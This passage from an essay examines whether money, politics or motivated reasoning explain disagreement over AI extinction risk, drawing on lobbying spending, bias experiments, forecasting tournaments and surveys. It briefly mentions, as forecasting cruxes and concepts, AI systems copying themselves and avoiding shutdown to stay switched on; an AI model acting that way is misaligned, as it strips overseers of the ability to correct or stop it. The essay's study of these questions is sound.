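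A rival network, Public First, followed some months later and says it wants tighter rules. Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit, on condition that none of it be spent on elections. Sledge reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. Bores lost, and the networks then grew cautious as public hostility rose. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes a similar contest between the two camps at state level.

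These payments fit the regulatory-capture explanation only in part. It predicts that leading firms will fund campaigns for regulation, and Anthropic does. But OpenAI's president funded the opposing campaign in the same year that its chief executive, Altman, called for a slowdown. A critic might answer that OpenAI's backers want to remove state rules so that the industry can write a single federal law, and that is possible. But if supporting regulation and opposing it both count as signs of capture, no spending could count against the explanation, and critics would be making the same kind of untestable claim that Andreessen objected to.

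The spending establishes premise 2 for some critics, such as Andreessen, whom Campaign Legal Center names as a donor, but not for Narayanan, Karpf or Gebru. An interest in defeating a state law is also not quite an interest in a low p(doom), because the law's opponents can instead argue that it is badly written or that China will win.

### The Mechanize essay and the salaries of those who warn

Most of the essay by Barnett and colleagues deals with arguments. It criticizes a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares training an AI to evolution, a process whose products are hard to predict. Barnett and his co-founders reply that evolution can adjust only an animal's genes, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in a neural network, which gives developers much closer control.

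When effective altruists discussed the essay online, they talked a lot about money. One reader found it hard to take the authors' arguments in good faith because their company's long-term aim is to automate all valuable work. Another replied that the same reasoning could be used against the other side. This reader said that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, paid him $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that donors would probably stop giving if the two men announced that the risk was very low.

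Other readers disputed the comparison. One said that Soares's pay was ordinary for the industry, since a safety researcher at OpenAI might start on $310,000 to $460,000 plus equity, and that Barnett would probably become a billionaire if his company succeeded. Another pointed out that Soares used to be a software engineer at Google and could easily go back.

These replies point to a better measure than salary, which is how much income a person would lose by giving up a belief. Soares may lose nothing, or even earn more. Yudkowsky's loss depends on what else he could do, which the readers disagreed about. Barnett has much more money at stake, but little of it depends on writing essays. He remarked that he could have kept quiet, or founded a company that did the same work under a safety label.

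Yudkowsky said he had once received a gift of cryptocurrency, partly so that he could afford to change his mind, and that he had already changed the institute's mission twice. The institute began by trying to build advanced AI quickly, turned to making AI safe after he saw the problem in 2001, and moved from technical research to warning the public in the early 2020s. The first change could have lost him his main donor, which is evidence of independence. But both changes were towards greater alarm, so they don't show that he could move as easily in the other direction.

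Barnett thought that people generally overestimate how much money influences such views and underestimate how much friends and colleagues do. If he is right, the salaries were the wrong thing to argue about, and Karpf's explanation deserves more attention than the theory of a corporate plot. Another reader noted that motivated reasoning is largely self-deception. People will give up a lot to keep a flattering picture of themselves, so a financial sacrifice doesn't prove that they reason without bias.

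The reader who had brought up the salaries did so to show how easily anyone can be accused of bias, without concluding that Yudkowsky was biased. This reader wanted people to stop making such accusations and regretted that only one comment so far had dealt with the substance of the essay.

### How much funding changes findings

Medicine offers the best measurements of how financial interests affect research. In a 2017 update of a review for Cochrane, a non-profit network that assesses medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined papers comparing drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies reported favourable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). Standard checks of research quality did not explain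 the gap, because the sponsored studies did as well as the others on most of them and better on keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment.

We can apply a distortion of this size to the earlier example of the witnesses. The disinterested witness said "high" with probability 0.8 if H was true and 0.2 if it was false, which averages 50%. Increasing that average by a factor of 1.27 brings it to 63.5%. A witness would reach 63.5% if she said "high" in 27% of the cases where she would honestly say "low". Her probabilities of saying "high" are then about 0.85 if H is true and 0.42 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is about 2, so hearing "high" from her raises the listener's probability of H from 50% to 67%. The disinterested witness would raise it to 80%, and the heavily motivated warner raised it only to 53%.

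A bias as strong as the one in drug research would be a good reason to give the testimony less weight, but not to dismiss most of it. For the figure to fall to 53%, a witness would have to say "high" at least three-quarters of the time when her honest answer was "low". "They are paid to worry" is a reason to disbelieve the witnesses only if payment distorts forecasts about AI far more than it distorts drug studies.

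It might, because a drug company has to run a trial on real patients and the results limit what it can say, whereas nothing comparable limits a forecast of extinction. The figure of 1.27 may also overstate the bias in medicine, because companies prefer to test drugs they already expect to work.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how funding can distort research without anyone lying. Under what they call "industrial selection", a company chooses researchers who already hold convenient views, pays them and leaves them alone. The money gives their side more papers, more students and better jobs. Donors who fear AI can have the same effect when they support researchers who share their fear. Asking whether a grant changed anybody's mind would miss this bias, so it is better to ask who failed to get a grant.

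Researchers can also choose methods that favour one answer. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of Meta, whose researchers counted results as significant at p < 0.1 when they measured its platforms' benefits to well-being. A later collaboration used a stricter standard to examine possible harms to the 2020 election. People who had left the platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump, with a raw p-value of 0.015. Correcting for the many outcomes tested raised the p-value to 0.076, which the researchers called not significant, though it would have been significant under the looser standard.

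In the paper's historical examples, tobacco, asbestos and oil companies all played down the harm their products did. History therefore gives us more reason to suspect an AI company that says its product is safe than one that says it is deadly. Critics who share Lennard's view can point to another tactic in the same paper, funding research that distracts people from a product's harms. Coca-Cola, for instance, paid for studies linking obesity to lack of exercise. But Coca-Cola was blaming something other than its own drinks, while an AI company that warns of extinction is blaming AI. The company would have to be distracting people from one harm of its product by warning of another that sounds much worse.

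### Who bothers to write a rebuttal

People who think that AI will probably kill everyone have a strong reason to write books, raise money and answer every objection. Those who find the idea unconvincing usually do nothing about it, because they have other concerns. A newcomer who compares the two sides will therefore find long, careful arguments for a high p(doom) and fewer, shorter, often angry replies. This difference comes from a motivation gap and would exist even if the risk were tiny.

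The gap also distorts any study of the critics' motives. Most people who doubt the risk never write about it, so the critics we can examine are those with some other reason to write, such as an investment, a political cause or a dislike of Rationalists. Their motives are a poor guide to why people in general doubt the danger. The same problem affects the warners to a lesser extent, since people who put the risk at 3% and carry on as before don't start organizations to warn about it. Surveys such as Grace's help because they also reach people who would never have volunteered an opinion.

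In 2024 one sceptic estimated that about half a billion dollars was funding work on AI safety, and could think of only a handful of people who made a living from doubting the risk. The sceptic predicted that industry might fund the sceptical side once regulation began to threaten profits, as oil companies had done in the climate debate. Leading the Future began in 2025. So far its known spending has gone on elections, which does little to produce the careful rebuttals that were missing.

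## What experiments show about motivated reasoning on opposing sides

People can have a motive to believe something without it affecting what they believe. According to premise 3 of the inconsistency charge, critics judge their own low estimates less strictly than other people's high ones. Psychologists have studied this habit mostly in American party politics, where large numbers of people with opposing views are easy to find.

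### The same evidence with its political meaning reversed

A single judgement can't reveal motivated reasoning, because a critic who says that a paper on AI risk is badly argued may be right. Psychologists therefore compare how people judge two pieces of evidence that differ only in which side they support.

In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper asked people with strong views on the death penalty to rate the methods of invented studies of whether executions deter murder. The studies came in two versions, with the same methods but opposite results. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty both tended to rate the research more highly when its result supported their view. In a 2003 study by Geoffrey Cohen, Democrats and Republicans both liked a welfare policy more when they read that their own party's members of Congress strongly supported it.

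Ditto, Liu and colleagues explain in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (2018) that these experiments assume a judgement shouldn't change when only an irrelevant detail changes. Researchers test for prejudice in the same way, by putting a man's or a woman's name on the same essay and comparing the marks.

### Whether one side is more biased

Ditto and colleagues combined 51 experiments of this kind, with 18,815 participants, all in the United States. For each experiment they calculated a correlation, r, between how favourably people judged the information and whether it suited their politics. An r of zero means no bias, and the average was 0.245, which is a modest effect. If one person sees the welcome version and another sees the unwelcome one, the first will give the higher rating about 64% of the time, compared with 50% without bias.

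Average bias was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, or about 63% and 65% on the same scale. Within each experiment, the difference between the two groups averaged only 0.009 (95% confidence interval −0.020 to 0.038). Published experiments showed more bias than unpublished ones (0.266 against 0.139), but neither set showed a clear difference between liberals and conservatives.

Individual experiments varied much more than these averages suggest. A negative number in the table means people preferred information that helped the other side.

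| Topic of the experiment | Participants | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 1,633 | 0.106 | 0.449 |
| Zika virus | 1,391 | 0.026 | 0.208 |
| Several social policies | 211 | 0.536 | −0.201 |
| Gun control | 156 | 0.270 | −0.248 |
| All 51 experiments | 18,815 | 0.235 | 0.255 |

Some of this variation is due to chance, especially in the small experiments. But Ditto and colleagues estimate that the true difference also varies, by up to about 0.175 in either direction.

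In *False Equivalence*, Baron and Jost (2019) reject the conclusion that the two sides are equally biased. Most of the experimenters had chosen their topics for other purposes, and Baron and Jost argue that these topics tended to hide differences between liberals and conservatives. The averages could then be equal even if one side is more biased in politics as a whole. Baron and Jost also argue that discussing bias makes no sense without a standard of accuracy, and that good habits of reasoning are more common among American liberals.

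Ditto et al. (2019), in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, answer that the experiments covered many of the main disputes in American politics, including abortion, immigration, taxes and global warming. They doubt that anyone could define a representative sample of all political topics. Most of the experimenters weren't comparing liberals with conservatives, and many hadn't published separate results for the two groups, so they had little reason to favor one result over another.

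The team also distinguishes bias from inaccuracy. Two people can reason equally fairly and still differ in accuracy if one reads a better newspaper. More accurate beliefs among liberals therefore wouldn't prove that liberals reason with less bias. Similarly, if the warners turned out to be right about AI, that wouldn't show they had weighed the evidence more fairly than the critics.

Both teams also offered political explanations. Baron and Jost wrote that social psychologists are under pressure to find false equivalences between left and right. Ditto and colleagues suggested that a discipline made up mostly of liberals finds it easier to notice conservative bias. Neither explanation helps much in deciding what the 51 experiments measured.

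Ditto et al. say that a fair comparison requires topics on which both sides have similar motives. Their result suggests that people with similar but opposing motives are about equally biased, but it doesn't cover cases where one side has much more at stake, as many critics say the warners do. Extinction risk is also a single topic, and on some individual topics one side was clearly more biased. The experiments give us good reason to doubt that either warners or critics are free of bias, but they don't measure how biased each side is.

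### When people dislike the remedy

People can also doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the proposed solutions. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested this idea in four studies. The first three, which included a correlational study and experiments, dealt with environmental science. Campbell and Kay concluded that Republicans may be more sceptical of environmental science partly because the most widely discussed remedies conflict with their values.

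In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, then evaluated a proposed remedy. Duke University, where both researchers worked, reported the results in *Denying problems when we don't like the political solutions* (2014). Among Republicans, 22% believed that temperatures would rise at least that much when the remedy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market, for example through new green technology. The remedy made no difference to what Democrats believed.

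Neither remedy was one that Democrats particularly object to, so these results don't show that only Republicans reason this way. The fourth study dealt with violent home break-ins and used a remedy that many liberals dislike. People who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often such break-ins happen when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws rather than tighter ones.

The researchers said larger samples would give a clearer picture. *Not My Pandemic*, a later study by researchers at Texas Tech University and the State University of New York at Buffalo, tested the idea on COVID-19 with 438 people. Conservatives were more likely to dismiss the risks of the disease when the researchers emphasised government regulation. Liberals were less likely to support emergency approval of vaccines when the researchers emphasised market remedies. The parallel is only partial, because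 the conservatives changed their view of the danger while the liberals changed their view of a policy.

In *Solution spillover*, Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025) describe the opposite effect, which they call solution attraction, in which people exaggerate a problem because they like the remedy. In four experiments, they took issues on which liberals and conservatives did not differ and paired them with liberal or conservative remedies. The two groups then disagreed about how serious the issues were.

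These findings suggest a prediction about AI, although none of the experiments asked about extinction. People who warn of extinction mainly propose regulation, including a slowdown. If solution aversion works here as it did with climate change, people who dislike regulation will give a lower p(doom) after reading about new rules than after reading about, say, private research into safer systems. If solution attraction works too, people who already want governments to control large companies will give a higher p(doom) when the remedy is regulation. The two groups' estimates would then move apart even though neither group had learned anything about AI.

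The study of break-ins also suggests that people who want a slowdown will be tempted to play down any problem whose proposed remedy is faster progress in AI, such as diseases that AI might help to cure or the danger of falling behind China.

Some critics don't fit the prediction. Bode dismisses talk of doomsday as panic but also complains that regulators no longer function, which an opponent of regulation would be unlikely to say. Solution aversion could still explain the dismissal if Bode objects only to rules that AI companies help to write. But anyone who adjusts the explanation to fit each critic needs separate evidence that the critic dislikes the remedy and that this dislike affected the critic's estimate of the risk.

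Ideology can also affect how risky people think AI is. In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, Castelo and Ward (2021) asked 400 people about uses of AI, mostly self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. The more socially conservative people were, the riskier they considered these uses. Some conservatives may therefore both dislike regulation and distrust AI, and the theory of solution aversion doesn't predict which will affect their p(doom) more.

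### A German experiment on AI

Hemesath and Tepe (2025) looked for motivated reasoning about AI itself, though not about extinction, in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*. They gave German adults a small table of results and asked which of two systems performed better. In one version, clerks handling parking permit applications left 348 people satisfied and 98 dissatisfied, while an AI system left 202 satisfied and 41 dissatisfied. The clerks satisfied more people in total, but the correct answer was the AI system because it satisfied a larger share, 83% compared with 78%.

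Other participants saw the same numbers with the labels swapped, so that the clerks did better. Control groups saw the numbers labeled "Municipality A" and "Municipality B". The parking experiment had 1,692 participants. A second experiment, with 2,464, used similar tables about the safety of self-driving cars and about predicting which prisoners would commit another serious crime after early release. Before seeing any tables, participants answered questions about their general attitude to AI and whether governments should regulate it more strictly.

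People's attitudes to AI strongly affected whether they chose the correct answer. In the parking experiment, people who strongly welcomed the correct answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose it than the control group, while those who found it very unwelcome were more than 20 points less likely. The results for cars were similar. In the prison example, participants did worse when the correct answer was unwelcome, but no better when it was welcome. Attitudes to AI didn't affect accuracy in the control groups for parking and cars, so people who disliked AI weren't simply worse at arithmetic.

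Views on regulation mattered less. Hemesath and Tepe found no clear effect on judgements about parking permits and an uncertain effect on judgements about cars. In the prison example, people did up to 15 points worse when the correct answer conflicted with their view of regulation. But the measure of these views was poor, because participants answered the regulation questions so inconsistently that the researchers used only one. The effects were stronger when they tried another question.

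The researchers also found no substantial differences in the bias by age, gender, education or political ideology. Educated people chose the correct answer more often, but they were influenced by their attitudes about as much as other people were.

People who like AI had trouble reading results that counted against it, which is close to what premise 3 says about critics, but people who dislike AI had the same trouble with results in its favour. Hemesath and Tepe combined the two groups in a single measure of how welcome the answer was, so their results don't show which group was more biased. Views on regulation had a weak effect, but this doesn't refute the prediction from solution aversion, because the tables described how well AI performed and proposed no remedy.

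Anyone can work out the right answer from these tables, but many participants got it wrong. Forecasts of extinction leave more room for interpretation, which may allow more bias, but researchers can't score them the same way.

### How people can disagree without wishful thinking

In a 2019 review of research on climate change, James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued that the evidence for motivated reasoning fits equally well with another explanation, that people want to be accurate but disagree about which evidence is credible. This is called an identification problem, because the evidence can't show which explanation is right.

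Suppose, for example, that a new study concludes that the evidence justifies a p(doom) of 10% or more. Before reading it, a warner gives this conclusion a 90% chance of being true, and a critic gives it a 10% chance. Both give the study a 50% chance of being sound. A sound study reaches the right conclusion 90% of the time, and a flawed one does so 50% of the time.

By Bayes' rule, the warner should conclude that the study is 62% likely to be sound, and the critic that it is only 26% likely. They rate the same study very differently, as people did in the death penalty experiment, although neither wants a particular answer. Each judges the study partly by how plausible its result seems, just as someone whose bathroom scales show an absurd weight concludes that the scales are broken.

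The study should still move both in the same direction. The warner becomes 95% sure of the conclusion, and the critic's probability rises from 10% to 21%. If the critic's probability fell instead, these assumptions couldn't explain it.

Different levels of trust have a similar effect, as the example of the two witnesses showed. Someone who trusts Hinton more than LeCun could reach a much higher estimate of p(doom) than someone who trusts LeCun more, even if neither person has money or friends at stake.

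Ditto et al. expected this objection, which Baron and Jost also make. Ditto et al. agree that prior beliefs may properly affect what people conclude, but not how they judge the quality of new evidence. They therefore excluded experiments that measured only people's general opinions afterwards, and kept those in which people judged the information itself.

The example shows that this precaution isn't always enough. The warner and the critic disagree about the study's quality, but it multiplies the odds each gives to its conclusion by the same factor, about 2.3. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Analytic Thinking and Political Belief Updating*, discuss experiments that seem to show more political bias among people who are better at reasoning. They criticise these experiments for asking people to judge new information without measuring what they believed afterwards, for neglecting people's specific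 prior beliefs, and for lacking an unbiased benchmark.

Other experiments are harder to explain this way. In one, people were more willing to accept an unclear mark on a ballot as a valid vote if it was for their own candidate. In another, they judged the same dirty campaign trick more harshly when the opposing party used it. Even a reasonable expectation that the other party cheats more often wouldn't justify judging the same trick more harshly.

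Ditto et al. also described typical results to 401 people and asked whether they showed bias. More than 90% said yes in each case, including 98% for an example in which someone rated a study's methods more highly because it supported their politics. The answers show how people use the word "bias", but they don't prove that the behaviour is irrational. Different prior beliefs can explain the kind of behaviour that 98% called biased.

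Researchers can do better by measuring what people believe beforehand. In *Learning Together Slowly*, Hill (2017) measured every quantity in Bayes' rule while people learned political facts, and found that they were only modestly biased. On average, they changed their beliefs about 73% as much as the rule required. When the information agreed with their existing beliefs, he could not distinguish their learning from perfect use of the rule.

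Researchers can also look for people who expect one thing and want another, as some people did in the 2016 American presidential election. *The Heart Trumps the Head* studies supporters of both candidates. Trump's supporters at first seemed more biased towards welcome news than Clinton's, but the researchers concluded that this was because more of Clinton's supporters already expected their candidate to win (279, compared with 127 of Trump's). Many people who expected their own candidate to win were already certain of it, so good news couldn't make them more confident.

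The same problem would distort a comparison of people with extreme views on AI. Yampolskiy, at 99%, can hardly become more worried, and LeCun, near zero, can hardly become less worried. Studying an AI company employee who owns shares but has a high p(doom) would be more informative. Such a person would welcome reassuring evidence even though it contradicts what they already believe, so accepting it too readily would suggest wishful thinking, and resisting it would suggest attachment to an existing belief.

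Attachment to what one already believes is called confirmation bias. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies political disputes over risk, distinguishes it from politically motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether it suits their side. The two are hard to tell apart, because people who have reasoned in their group's favour for years will have beliefs that match the group's. The difference matters to critics who say that warners are "paid to worry", because pay doesn't explain the warnings if the warners are only attached to their existing beliefs.

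Almost nobody wants human extinction, so the motive of a biased person who warns about it is less clear than that of a biased voter. That person would have to want something else that comes with the belief, such as being proved right, keeping friends or getting a law passed. An experiment on wishful thinking about p(doom) would have to measure that wish separately.

### Why each side sees the fault in the other

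In 2002 the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross used the term "bias blind spot" for the tendency Ballantyne warns about, to see bias more readily in others than in oneself. In one of their experiments, participants who had rated themselves as better than average read an explanation of how people overrate themselves, but still insisted that their ratings were accurate and objective.

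Pronin's explanation is that people look for bias in their own thoughts but judge others by their behavior. Because bias usually works without our noticing, we look inward and find only reasons for our views. When a stranger's opinions suit his employer, we suspect the employer's influence.

Ditto and colleagues found a similar pattern between political parties when they asked 951 American visitors to a website how well the word "biased" described the average Democrat and the average Republican. Democrats and Republicans each rated the other party as substantially more biased than their own. Different standards of bias probably don't explain this, because liberals and conservatives among the 401 people in the later test agreed on what counts as bias. The researchers suggest, in a remark quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Bias Is Blind*, that "we may simply recognize bias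 in others better than we see it in ourselves".

Training in research doesn't seem to prevent bias. Ditto et al. cite a 1975 experiment in which liberal psychologists, whose profession includes the study of bias, considered a manuscript better and more publishable when its results favoured a left-wing group. AI researchers on either side have no obvious reason to expect to do better.

So Premise 3 is probably true of many critics, and the blind spot explains how that can happen without dishonesty. Warners who accuse them of inconsistency can overlook the bias in a high estimate in the same way.

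## Whether views on extinction risk divide along political lines

It isn't obvious that people who warn of extinction and their critics are opposed in the way Democrats and Republicans are. The critics come from both the left and the right, while the experiments on motivated reasoning mostly compared Democrats with Republicans on issues where the parties were already far apart. Yet critics assume that the disagreement about p(doom) is political when they explain high estimates, and defenders assume the same in their reply.

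### What opponents say they disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed what guests said about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. The podcast consists of long interviews with scientists, executives and other public figures. Two language models separately broke each guest's remarks into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third model compared the two versions and decided the final one. Human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting arguments and had no reservations about 196.

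The models sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. For example, LeCun's claim that a personal AI assistant will block manipulative messages, as a spam filter does, is a premise about causes. The models also filled in premises that speakers left unstated, which included 42.5% of guests' value premises.

The interviews contained 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Pairing each optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker gave 9,182 pairs. In 82.0% of these pairs, nobody could consistently hold both conclusions, so the two sides of the extinction debate are not just misunderstanding each other. In a similar analysis of AI's effect on human relationships, only 25.7% of pairs were inconsistent, because optimists and pessimists were often talking about different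 things.

Koçak and colleagues then looked for the root of each conflict, a disagreement that would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences. If people disagreed about every type of premise equally often, the two columns below would match. Definitions make up the small remainder.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
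| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

LeCun and Yampolskiy, a typical pair of opponents in this debate, both consider extinction unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from a failure. LeCun argues that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, while Yampolskiy argues that there is no second chance after extinction.

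These results count against the idea that the two sides simply want different things, but we can learn much less from them about motives. Koçak and colleagues studied the reasons people gave in public, and an investor who cared more about profit than about human survival would be unlikely to admit it on a podcast. The researchers write that they "make no claims about why speakers make the arguments they do".

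Motivated reasoning would also tend to show up as disagreement over causes or forecasts, which are harder to check than current facts and so leave more room for wishful thinking. In Campbell and Kay's climate experiment, for instance, politics affected a forecast, and this method would have recorded the result as a disagreement over forecasts. The identification problem therefore applies here too, since honest and biased differences would look the same in the table.

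Koçak and colleagues answer a narrower objection, that speakers hide their values and the models fail to detect them. About a third of the disagreements over AI and human relationships were about values, so the method can find such disagreements where they exist.

### Forecasters who tried to persuade each other

Sharing evidence might narrow disagreements about causes and forecasts, and the Forecasting Research Institute has twice tested whether it does. In 2022 it brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons or other dangers, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events a year or two ahead. The organisers rewarded them for sharing persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. The median AI expert still put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 about eight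 times as high as the median superforecaster did.

The experts also gave higher estimates than the superforecasters for every other extinction risk, including nuclear war, although the gap was largest for AI. A financial interest in AI can't explain the gap over nuclear war, but people who study any danger for a living may tend to overrate it.

The second attempt was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran it in April and May 2023 and reported it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 concerned participants whom they expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open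 Philanthropy, a foundation that funded the project, and other effective altruists recommended the concerned participants.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on an online forum and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's position. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Participants summarised each other's positions well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why the estimates stayed so far apart.

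Even this small change had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model that spring. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who had made a typing error.

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about the longer term. They and the organisers suggested about 250. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to reduce a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration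 on AI risk* points out that people who disagree a lot are unlikely to find one question that would greatly reduce their disagreement, because if there were one, they would already disagree less.

Longer-term expectations explained more of the gap. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 (median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

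The sceptics gave a 30% chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. The concerned group gave 40%. People who can't bear to think badly of AI would be unlikely to give a figure as high as 30%, so that description doesn't fit these sceptics.

People with a low p(doom) also did not necessarily oppose action. One sceptic called a 1% risk high. Another wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. Under the definitions used here, someone who thinks this way could be a warner despite being in the sceptical group.

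Rosenberg and colleagues connect the remaining disagreement to broader assumptions. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. A reader of the institute's summary suggested that this trust might result from their position rather than cause it, because predicting a break with history requires more explanation. The podcast interviews are consistent with this suggestion, as pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones (5.85 on average, against 5.47).

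Group loyalty may still have played a part. In both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds. The researchers think people probably treated this as a sign of new evidence and weren't just trying to fit in, but the study couldn't separate the two. The finding suggests that if Karpf is right to worry about how friends influence warners, he should worry about sceptics too.

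Another reader thought the motives were unequal, because people who warn of extinction are among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. The reader is right that sounding the alarm can be flattering. But superforecasters also have a reputation, which rests largely on not being carried away by dramatic stories.

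Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions have been settled, 38 of the 172 by the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. But both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

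The experts expected faster change in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen. This looks more like a general view of technology than a bias about AI. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. Neither side can use these results to show that its p(doom) is more reliable.

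Superforecasters also aren't optimistic about every kind of AI risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The median expert said 62%, and the median member of the public said 35%.

### Whether familiarity with the arguments causes concern

For the 2025 survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field questioned 111 people, most of them academics who work on machine learning. Only 21% knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The better people knew this idea, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. This link could reflect either the strength of the arguments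 or the kind of people who read them.

The correlation was weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Roughly ten safety researchers may have produced much of that correlation. Most of them were recruited through a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. They knew the terms far better than the other respondents did, and on a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 among academics. They may well have been worried about the risks before they learned the terms. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted took part, and those interested in safety may have been more willing to answer.

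Field also ran an experiment in which respondents were randomly assigned one of four short texts, which avoids the problem that people usually choose whether to read about the subject. Three texts were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. People's views hardly changed, and Field could not show that the warnings had any effect. But only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. It also tested only a few minutes of reading, which is a poor substitute for studying the subject.

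*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a larger effect from longer exposure to the arguments. At the event, held at Harvard, Soares gave a short talk on the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, then took questions and counterarguments from an interviewer. Of the 89 people who answered the survey both before and after, 33% raised their estimates and 7% lowered them. Among the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

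This is some evidence that hearing the arguments makes newcomers more worried, at least for an evening. But no comparison group heard a different talk, and Soares is a co-author of the paper. People who have just listened to a speaker may also feel pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll.

Before the talk, audience members who knew the subject well were no more worried than the rest. That seems to contradict Field's finding, but everyone there had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People who knew the arguments and found them silly probably didn't attend.

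The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration are harder for the warners to explain. They had read a long series of essays on AI risk, questioned specialists and spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, and their median estimate was still 0.12%. These sceptics were probably more resistant to persuasion than most, since the researchers had picked people who stayed below 1% in the earlier tournament. But they show that a person can understand the arguments well and remain unconvinced. Unfamiliarity may explain why some people have never worried about extinction, but it can't explain the difference between 0.12% and 20% among people who have studied the same arguments.

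### Democrats and Republicans

The clearest sign of a political dispute would be that people's party predicts their answers. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed elected officials in American counties, towns and cities, 524 in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most of AI's effects, including more surveillance, more misinformation and worse mental health. They differed more about what governments should do, with Democrats giving more support to a wide range of policies, including rules to make AI systems safe and fair.

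That gap narrowed from 32 points to 16 between the two surveys. The share of Republican officials who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 43% to 68%, while among Democrats it rose from 75% to 84%. Over the same period, OpenAI released ChatGPT, AI became a subject of everyday conversation, and the share of all officials who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

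Republicans who disliked regulation mostly didn't expect less harm from AI, although they would have if solution aversion had worked as it did in the climate experiment. This suggests that, at least in 2022 and 2023, officials could dislike a remedy without denying the problem. The comparison is indirect, because nobody varied the remedy, and the main findings concern surveillance, jobs and similar matters rather than extinction.

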